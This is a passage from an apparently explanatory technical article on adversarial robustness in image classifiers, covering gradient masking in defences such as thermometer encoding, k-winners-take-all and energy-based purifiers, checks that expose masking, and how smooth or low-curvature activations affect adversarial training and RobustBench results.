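| Input transformations such as rebuilding the image from clean patches, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training alone keeps about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, so adding thermometer encoding made the network less robust. The network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack. The study found no gradient masking in adversarial training itself and could not reduce its claimed robustness.

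Masking can also be accidental. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found a defence that passed its outputs through $\log(\exp(y))$. Mathematically this returns $y$, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. After removing this step, they broke the defence.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tried to destroy the gradient by replacing ReLU with an activation called k-WTA. It keeps the $k$ largest of a layer's $N$ outputs and sets the rest to zero, where $k$ is a fixed share of $N$, such as 10%.

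ReLU and max-pooling switch without a jump in their output. A ReLU unit's output has already reached zero when it turns off, and two positions in a pooling window have equal values when the maximum moves from one to the other. A k-WTA unit, however, can drop from a large value straight to zero while another jumps up from zero.

Suppose a layer has two units with values 3.0 and 2.9, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. With ReLU, raising the second value to 3.1 changes the result from 0.1 to −0.1. With k-WTA and $k = 1$, the same change takes the result from 3.0 to −3.1.

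A k-WTA network is still linear inside each region, but its output jumps at the boundaries between regions. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer, even small changes to the input almost always change which units stay active. They argue that training still works because the jumps are much sparser as the weights change than as the image changes.

"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" tests a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against four white-box attacks with a budget of 0.031. With ordinary training, the lowest accuracy under these attacks was 13.1% with k-WTA and 0% with ReLU. With adversarial training, it was 50.7% with k-WTA and 43.6% with ReLU. The paper discusses the 2018 results and argues that no smooth stand-in for k-WTA was known, and that the errors of any stand-in would accumulate from layer to layer.

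Tramèr and colleagues found that within a 0.1% change to the input, the loss stays nearly flat, jumps, then stays flat again. The gradient on a flat stretch gives no information about the next jump. PGD with 400 steps found adversarial images seemingly by chance.

They therefore estimated the average gradient over a neighbourhood about as large as the perturbation budget, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step. After 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The k-WTA network was far less robust than the ReLU network it was meant to improve on. As with thermometer encoding, adversarial training had used an attack that rarely found the network's weaknesses.

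Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with existing techniques, although nearly all the designers had tested their own defence with a custom attack.

### Differentiating through a gradient

Some defences take gradient steps themselves. An energy-based purifier uses a network $U$ that gives each image a number, its energy, which is low for natural images. Before classifying an image, the defence moves it towards lower energy in many small, noisy steps:

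$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \nabla U(x_k) + \eta\, \xi_k$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\xi_k$ is random noise. A white-box attacker has to differentiate every step. The derivative of one step is

$$\frac{\partial x_{k+1}}{\partial x_k} = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \nabla^2 U(x_k)$$

where $\nabla^2 U$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$. If $U$ uses ReLU or leaky ReLU, it is linear inside each region and its second derivatives are zero. The derivative of each step is then the identity matrix $I$, and so is the product over 1,500 steps. The attacker gets the same gradient as if the purifier did nothing, which is BPDA with the identity function.

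The purifier does change the image, but its response to a change in the image consists of jumps, like rounding, because $\nabla U$ jumps when a unit of $U$ switches. An exact derivative does not capture any of these jumps.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoided this by training a new energy network with the same structure and a smooth activation:

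$$f(z) = 0.51 z + 0.49\sqrt{z^2 + 0.0001} - 0.0049$$

This function is nearly a leaky ReLU. Far from zero, its slope is 0.02 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$. Its second derivative is a narrow spike, about 49 at $z = 0$ and 0.05 at $z = 0.1$, but the spike still carries information about the purifier.

Standard backpropagation also ran out of memory after 150 purification steps. MEFA saves only the image and noise at each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which keeps memory use constant but takes about twice as long. The table gives accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images with an attack budget of 8/255. The defence classified each image by averaging over 50 purifications. The two diffusion purifiers remove noise from the image with networks that already use SiLU, a smooth activation.

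| Purifier | No attack | Purifier treated as the identity in the backward pass | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based, smooth activation | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

Each row compares two attacks on the same network, and the attack using the exact gradient was much stronger in all three. BPDA broke many of the 2018 defences, but these results show that a poor stand-in can make a defence look safe.

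The 6.08% doesn't apply to the original energy-based defence, which uses a leaky-ReLU purifier. Du and colleagues compare that figure with the 54.90% that the defence's designers reported, but their own BPDA attack on the leaky-ReLU purifier gave an accuracy of 53.50%. They left a full attack on purifiers with non-smooth activations to future work. An attacker could try using the smooth second derivative in the backward pass only, or make adversarial images on the smooth purifier and transfer them. Until someone runs such an attack, the evidence for the original's robustness comes from attacks whose gradients contain no information about the purifier.

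### Do ReLU's zeros protect an intrusion detector?

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, treat ReLU's zero slope as a benefit. Their networks detect malicious traffic on a computer network. The attacker changes the features of a malicious connection so that the detector accepts it as harmless.

One study tested about 2,200 configurations of fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features, and ReLU, tanh or ELU activations (ELU is a smooth relative of ReLU). At every depth, attacks succeeded least often against the ReLU networks. The study recommends a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU, without any explicit defence.

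At a budget of 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against this design. Against adversarially trained ReLU networks with all the features, they succeeded more than 50% of the time with four hidden layers and more than 60% with five. The networks differ in depth, features and training, so this comparison can't show that the small network is better than adversarial training.

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, which they call "a defensive phenomenon". They argue that off units block the gradient and leave the attack with fewer directions to follow. If so, the experiments measured a weakness of the attacks. All three attacks (FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method) follow the input gradient. The study ran no gradient-free attack, no transfer attack and no attack with an unlimited budget, so it can't tell whether evasive versions of the same connections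 exist nearby.

Some results don't look like gradient masking. PGD and the iterative method generally did better than FGSM, and larger perturbation budgets led to more successful attacks. Inactive ReLUs alone are unlikely to remove the gradient completely. The narrowest hidden layers had 64 units, and if each were active half the time independently, all 64 would be inactive for about one in $10^{19}$ inputs. The ReLU networks may be more robust for another reason, such as smaller gradients. Saturated outputs are another possibility, since the networks classified up to 100% of clean traffic correctly and may have been very confident.

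Transfer attacks would be an easy test, because the study already had tanh and ELU networks trained on the same data, and their adversarial examples could be tried on the ReLU networks. elShehaby and Matrawy themselves point out that real attackers rarely have access to a detector's gradients, and that the most practical attacks make blind changes without using gradients. Gradient masking doesn't protect against those attacks.

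### Checks that expose masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs in an evaluation:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
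- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

The ballot networks showed two of these signs. The VGG-16's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 0% to 45.3% as the budget grew from 64/255 to 255/255, and the attack on the first ResNet-20 never succeeded. Thermometer encoding showed another, because images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

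A further check is to replace the gradient with random noise. If the attack does as well with noise as with the real gradient, the gradient contains nothing useful. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used this check to test defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. In a 400-step PGD attack on a compression network called Hyperprior with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 78.92% with the real gradient and 79.22% with noise. At 16/255, the attack worked slightly better with noise: accuracy was 76.58% with noise and 77.84% with the gradient.

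They also attacked several defences with different gradients. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an attack budget of 4/255. CRDR is a compression network that can fill in realistic detail when it reconstructs an image.

| Where the gradient comes from | Hyperprior | JPEG | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.7 | 70.3 | 61.7 |
| The classifier alone, ignoring the defence | 48.8 | 65.7 | 59.8 |
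| The defence and the classifier | 78.8 | 8.7 | 35.9 |
| The defence treated as the identity | 10.9 | 18.7 | 56.4 |
| A second network trained to imitate the defence | 1.0 | 5.2 | 47.6 |

For Hyperprior, an attack that knew nothing about the defence did far better than one with full access, and the imitation network broke the defence almost completely. (JPEG has no useful derivative of its own, so the attack through the defence used a smooth version.)

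For CRDR, by contrast, the gradient through the defence gave the strongest attack. Räber and colleagues conclude that CRDR's realism, rather than masking, makes images harder to attack. But their ten-step attacks overstate this effect. On a sample of 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.1% after ten steps to 19.2% after 400. They report the noise test only for Hyperprior.

A network can pass some of these checks and still have masked gradients. Xiao and colleagues found that transfer attacks on k-WTA were weaker than white-box attacks. The ordinarily trained network kept 62.6% accuracy under transfer attacks and 13.1% under white-box attacks. They took this as evidence that the usual sign of masking was absent. But Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy.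 They recommend attacks that query the defended network itself, using either its scores or only its final answer. These can match gradient attacks if run for long enough, and can do better when gradients are masked.

The original nine-pixel network passes the unlimited-budget check because PGD fools it once the budget is large enough. At a budget of 0.2, PGD from the clean image fails, but about 3% of random images fool the network, so a hundred random tries would find one about 95% of the time. For a full-size photograph, even 100,000 random images may not include an adversarial one.

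## Do smooth activations help when a network is trained against attacks?

Adversarial training is limited by the strength of the attack it uses. Thermometer encoding and k-WTA weakened that attack so much that the trained networks were easier to fool than ordinary adversarially trained ones. ReLU's mask also makes an attack miss useful changes, so it might weaken training in the same way, though less severely. If so, a smooth activation should give a more robust network.

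### Two backward passes in every update

For each batch, adversarial training uses input gradients to alter the images (the inner step), then weight gradients to update the network on them (the outer step). A ten-step PGD attack needs ten backward passes before the weight update, which needs one more. A one-step attack needs much less computation, and Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that training with a one-step attack takes only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training.

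In adversarial training, ReLU's mask multiplies the backward signal both in the inner step, which finds the attack, and in the outer step, which updates the weights. In the nine-pixel network, filter B is off on the clean image, and PGD started from there never turns it on. B therefore gets no weight gradient in the outer step either, so training does not fix the weakness.

The inner step can keep ReLU in the forward pass but use the slope of a steep softplus, $\sigma(10z)$, in the backward pass. B's top-left unit, with a pre-activation of −0.1, then passes back 27% of its gradient. If ties in the pooling window go to the first position, −1.08 of the original −4 reaches the centre pixel. That just outweighs the +1 from filter A, so one step of 0.2 reaches the adversarial image that PGD missed. The unit is on in that image, so the ordinary weight gradient can now reach it. One outer step with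 a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its pre-activation there from 0.3 to −0.37, which turns it off.

### ReLU forward, softplus backward

Xie and colleagues tried the same substitution with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained it for 100 epochs against a one-step attack with a random start and a budget of 4/255, then tested it with 200-step PGD at the same budget. They always used ReLU in the forward pass and changed only its slope in the backward pass, in the inner step, the outer step or both.

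| Where the softplus slope replaced ReLU's | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Inner step (attack) | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Outer step (weight update) | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The outer step accounts for more of the gain than the inner one. The softplus slope strengthens the attack only slightly on adversarially trained networks. Using the softplus slope in a one-step attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 from 16.9% to 12.9%, but that of an adversarially trained one only from 48.7% to 48.0%. Lee and Chandrakasan's corrections for switching and small losses also had little effect on adversarially trained networks.

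The softplus slope gives the wrong gradient for a ReLU network, but using it in the outer step lowered the loss on the training images from 2.71 to 2.59. It also slightly raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained without attacks, from 76.8% to 77.0%.

The differences in the table are small compared with the possible error in a PGD test. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report the accuracy of four robust ImageNet networks under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy is 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack, depending on the network. A stronger test could therefore change the size of the smaller gains, or even their order.

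### Would more computing do the same?

Using two attack steps instead of one, still with ReLU's own slope, raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. Xie and colleagues conclude that more computation can make up for ReLU's effect on the inner step.

Doubling the training time to 200 epochs lowered the ReLU network's training loss to 2.62 and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. "Smooth Adversarial Training" takes this as evidence that longer training can't make up for ReLU's poor gradient in the outer step, where the weights are updated. The drop could instead come from robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training often keeps improving robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on new ones. The control would be more convincing if the longer run had been stopped when robust accuracy on held-out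 images was highest.

### Changing the forward pass as well

Robust accuracy reached 38.7% with the steep softplus in both passes, and every other smooth function that Xie and colleagues tried did better. SiLU did best, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 9.3 points higher than ReLU's, while using the softplus slope in the backward pass alone had gained 3.9 points over ReLU.

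Unlike ReLU, most smooth activations also respond to negative pre-activations. To separate the two properties, Xie and colleagues designed a function that is smooth but still zero for negative inputs:

$$\text{SmoothReLU}(z) = \begin{cases} z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(\alpha z + 1) & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Its slope for positive $z$ is $\alpha z / (1 + \alpha z)$, which rises from 0 towards 1. Training adjusts $\alpha$, which starts at a large value such as 400. When $\alpha = 400$, the slope is already 0.8 at $z = 0.01$.

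SmoothReLU reached 40.3% robust accuracy even though its off units block the signal as completely as ReLU's do, so the zeros can't be the main reason for ReLU's poor result here. Softplus, which lets off units pass on a signal, gained less. SmoothReLU removes the jump in slope from 0 to 1. It also makes the slope smaller for every unit that is on, and if training lowers $\alpha$ a lot, the function could end up far from ReLU.

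A second experiment varied the size of the jump in slope at zero. ELU equals $z$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^z - 1)$ for negative ones, so its slope is continuous at zero only when $\alpha = 1$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. CELU, a version whose slope is continuous for every $\alpha$, lost only 0.5 points. But ELU with $\alpha = 2$ also has a slope of almost 2 just below zero, which amplifies the signal there, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the jump's.

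The gap between ReLU and SiLU was smaller in larger networks but did not disappear. A 152-layer ResNeXt (a wider relative of ResNet) given larger images had a robust accuracy of 46.3% with ReLU and 51.2% with SiLU. The best network, an EfficientNet-L1 with SiLU, reached 58.6% robust accuracy and 82.2% accuracy on clean images.

Xie and colleagues call the extra robustness "free", meaning free compared with adversarial training on ReLU. Compared with ordinary training, the ResNet-50 with SiLU lost 7.1 points of clean accuracy and the EfficientNet-L1 lost 1.9. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the clean accuracy of 30 robust ImageNet networks was on average 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary networks of matching architecture.

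Max-pooling isn't smooth either, but they left it unchanged because a ResNet has only one max-pooling layer and EfficientNet has none. Their results therefore don't show whether smoother pooling would help.

### CIFAR-10 gives a different answer

Xie and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus, SmoothReLU and GELU beat ReLU by 0.7 to 2.3 points. SiLU, which did best on ImageNet, and ELU were clearly worse than ReLU. Their training error was also higher, by 4.1 and 10.6 points respectively, so they were underfitting. Xie and colleagues suspected that the training settings were the cause and left the question to later work.

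Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared activations on CIFAR-10 with a stronger training recipe. SiLU came first, but by only 0.8 points, or 1.13 when they added 500,000 unlabelled photographs. The ranking of the other activations changed between the two settings, and they called ReLU "a good choice". The extra photographs mattered much more than the activation, raising the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 50.80% to 58.41%.

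*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each activation, then compared ReLU with SiLU, softplus and GELU in networks of many sizes on three datasets. With a standard 100-epoch recipe, the smooth functions did not beat ReLU in most cases. With 400 epochs and averaged weights, they did, especially SiLU. The smooth functions did well only when weight decay was not applied to the batch normalisation parameters. A researcher who changes only the activation may therefore be measuring how well the existing settings suit each function.

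Smooth activations can keep their advantage over ReLU when the training attack is stronger. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), CELU beat ReLU on both clean and robust accuracy when the training attack used many PGD steps.

### Smoothness or curvature?

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that curvature, rather than smoothness, is the property to look at. Curvature here is the largest value of the activation's second derivative, which measures how abruptly the slope changes. It is 0.5 for SiLU, about 0.8 for GELU, $\beta/4$ for softplus with sharpness $\beta$, and infinite for ReLU.

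After 200 epochs of training against ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with ReLU had 82.46% robust accuracy on the training images and 49.25% on the test images. With SiLU, the figures were 56.15% and 48.91%. SiLU removed most of the overfitting but didn't make the network more robust on new images. At each network's best point during training, ReLU was ahead, with 51.06% against 49.41%.

On CIFAR-100, SiLU's robust accuracy was 5.5 points higher than ReLU's at the end of training (24.29% against 18.81%). The two were level at their best checkpoints, so early stopping gave ReLU most of SiLU's benefit, although SiLU kept slightly higher clean accuracy.

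Two of their results separate the effect of curvature from that of smoothness. Leaky ReLU isn't smooth, but a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs makes its change of slope small, and it overfitted very little. LiSHT, a smooth function with high curvature, overfitted more than ReLU. Width also mattered. A wide ResNet with SiLU and a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a factor of 15, but very wide ReLU networks caught up with the best SiLU result.

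Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that curvature can also be too low. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with softplus and two related families of functions, at up to 50 levels of sharpness each, and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when the curvature was between 4 and 10, and fell above and below that range.

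| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | infinite | 84.52% | 51.24% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 28$ | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| $z\,\sigma(14z)$, a steeper SiLU | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The best functions here are close to ReLU, with the corner rounded off over a narrow range. For example, softplus with $\beta = 28$ has a slope of 0.06 at a pre-activation of −0.1 and 0.94 at 0.1. Leaky ReLU, which has no zero slopes, did no better than ReLU.

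Singla and colleagues had seen part of the same pattern. When they raised the curvature of SiLU from 0.25 to 5, robust accuracy on the test images rose from 45.24% to 50.63%, even though overfitting increased. At its best point, the network with a curvature of 5 beat ReLU by 0.33 points. Yu and colleagues report a gain about ten times as large, but they trained each setting only once and tuned the curvature of their own functions without tuning the ordinary activations.

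Their explanation is less well supported than the measurements. They argue that moderate curvature leads to a flatter loss, one that changes less when the weights change, and that flatter solutions generalize better to new images. By their measure, the loss was flattest for curvatures between 4 and 10, but they measured this on networks trained without attacks.

SiLU's effect ranges from a gain of 9.3 points on ImageNet to a loss of 3.3 on CIFAR-10. Neither smoothness nor curvature alone can explain the difference, since SiLU has the same smoothness and curvature in both cases. The steep softplus is more consistent and beat ReLU on both datasets, though the version Xie and colleagues used has a curvature of 2.5, which is below the range Yu and colleagues recommend.

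### What the most robust networks use

In April 2026, the best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard kept 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard as of July 2026 dated from 2024. The table tracks the record through wide ResNets, whose names give the number of layers and the width factor. Synthetic images come from a generative model.

| Network | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
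|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues' method) | none | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | none | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | unlabelled photographs | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million synthetic | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

The three WideResNet-70-16 entries share an architecture but differ by up to 13.5 points, more than any activation has gained in a controlled test. Their training methods differ as well as their data, so the data may not explain the whole gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the last two networks in the table. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they model robustness as a function of network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images.

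RobustBench lists each network's architecture but not its activation. Gowal and colleagues used SiLU in the second- and third-placed networks. The fourth, at 71.07%, comes from *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which recommends smooth activations without learned parameters. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, which recommends ReLU for its basic block, has an entry at 65.79%. k-WTA, a discontinuous activation, is sixth from the bottom at 7.40%.

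The wide ResNets have no max-pooling layers and shrink their grids with strided convolutions. On ImageNet, the strongest networks are Swin transformers and ConvNeXts, whose standard designs use GELU and also have no max-pooling between stages. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, Reznik and colleagues list accuracies under AutoAttack, with a budget of 4/255, of 62.3% for a Swin-L, 60.1% for a ConvNeXt-L, 49.7% for a ViT-B and 42.2% for a ResNet-101. The ResNet-101 has less than a quarter as many weights as the Swin-L or the ConvNeXt-L and was trained on a shorter schedule with weaker augmentation, so the comparison doesn't show that GELU caused the difference.

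Other parts of the design matter as well. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) got large gains by replacing the usual first layer, a single widely strided convolution that cuts the image into separate patches, with a stack of ordinary convolutions.

Some networks near the top of the ranking use MeanSparse, and their AutoAttack scores deserve less trust. After training, MeanSparse adds an operation that removes small variations of each feature around its mean. Added to the leading WideResNet-94-16, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but a PGD variant that used BPDA to get a gradient through the new operation lowered this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. For the fourth-placed network, MeanSparse raised accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the BPDA attack lowered it to 68.94%. Bunzel ranks networks by AutoAttack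 alone and so puts MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet leader in that ranking, a Swin-L with MeanSparse at 62.12%, also has only an AutoAttack score there, and the same attack might lower it.
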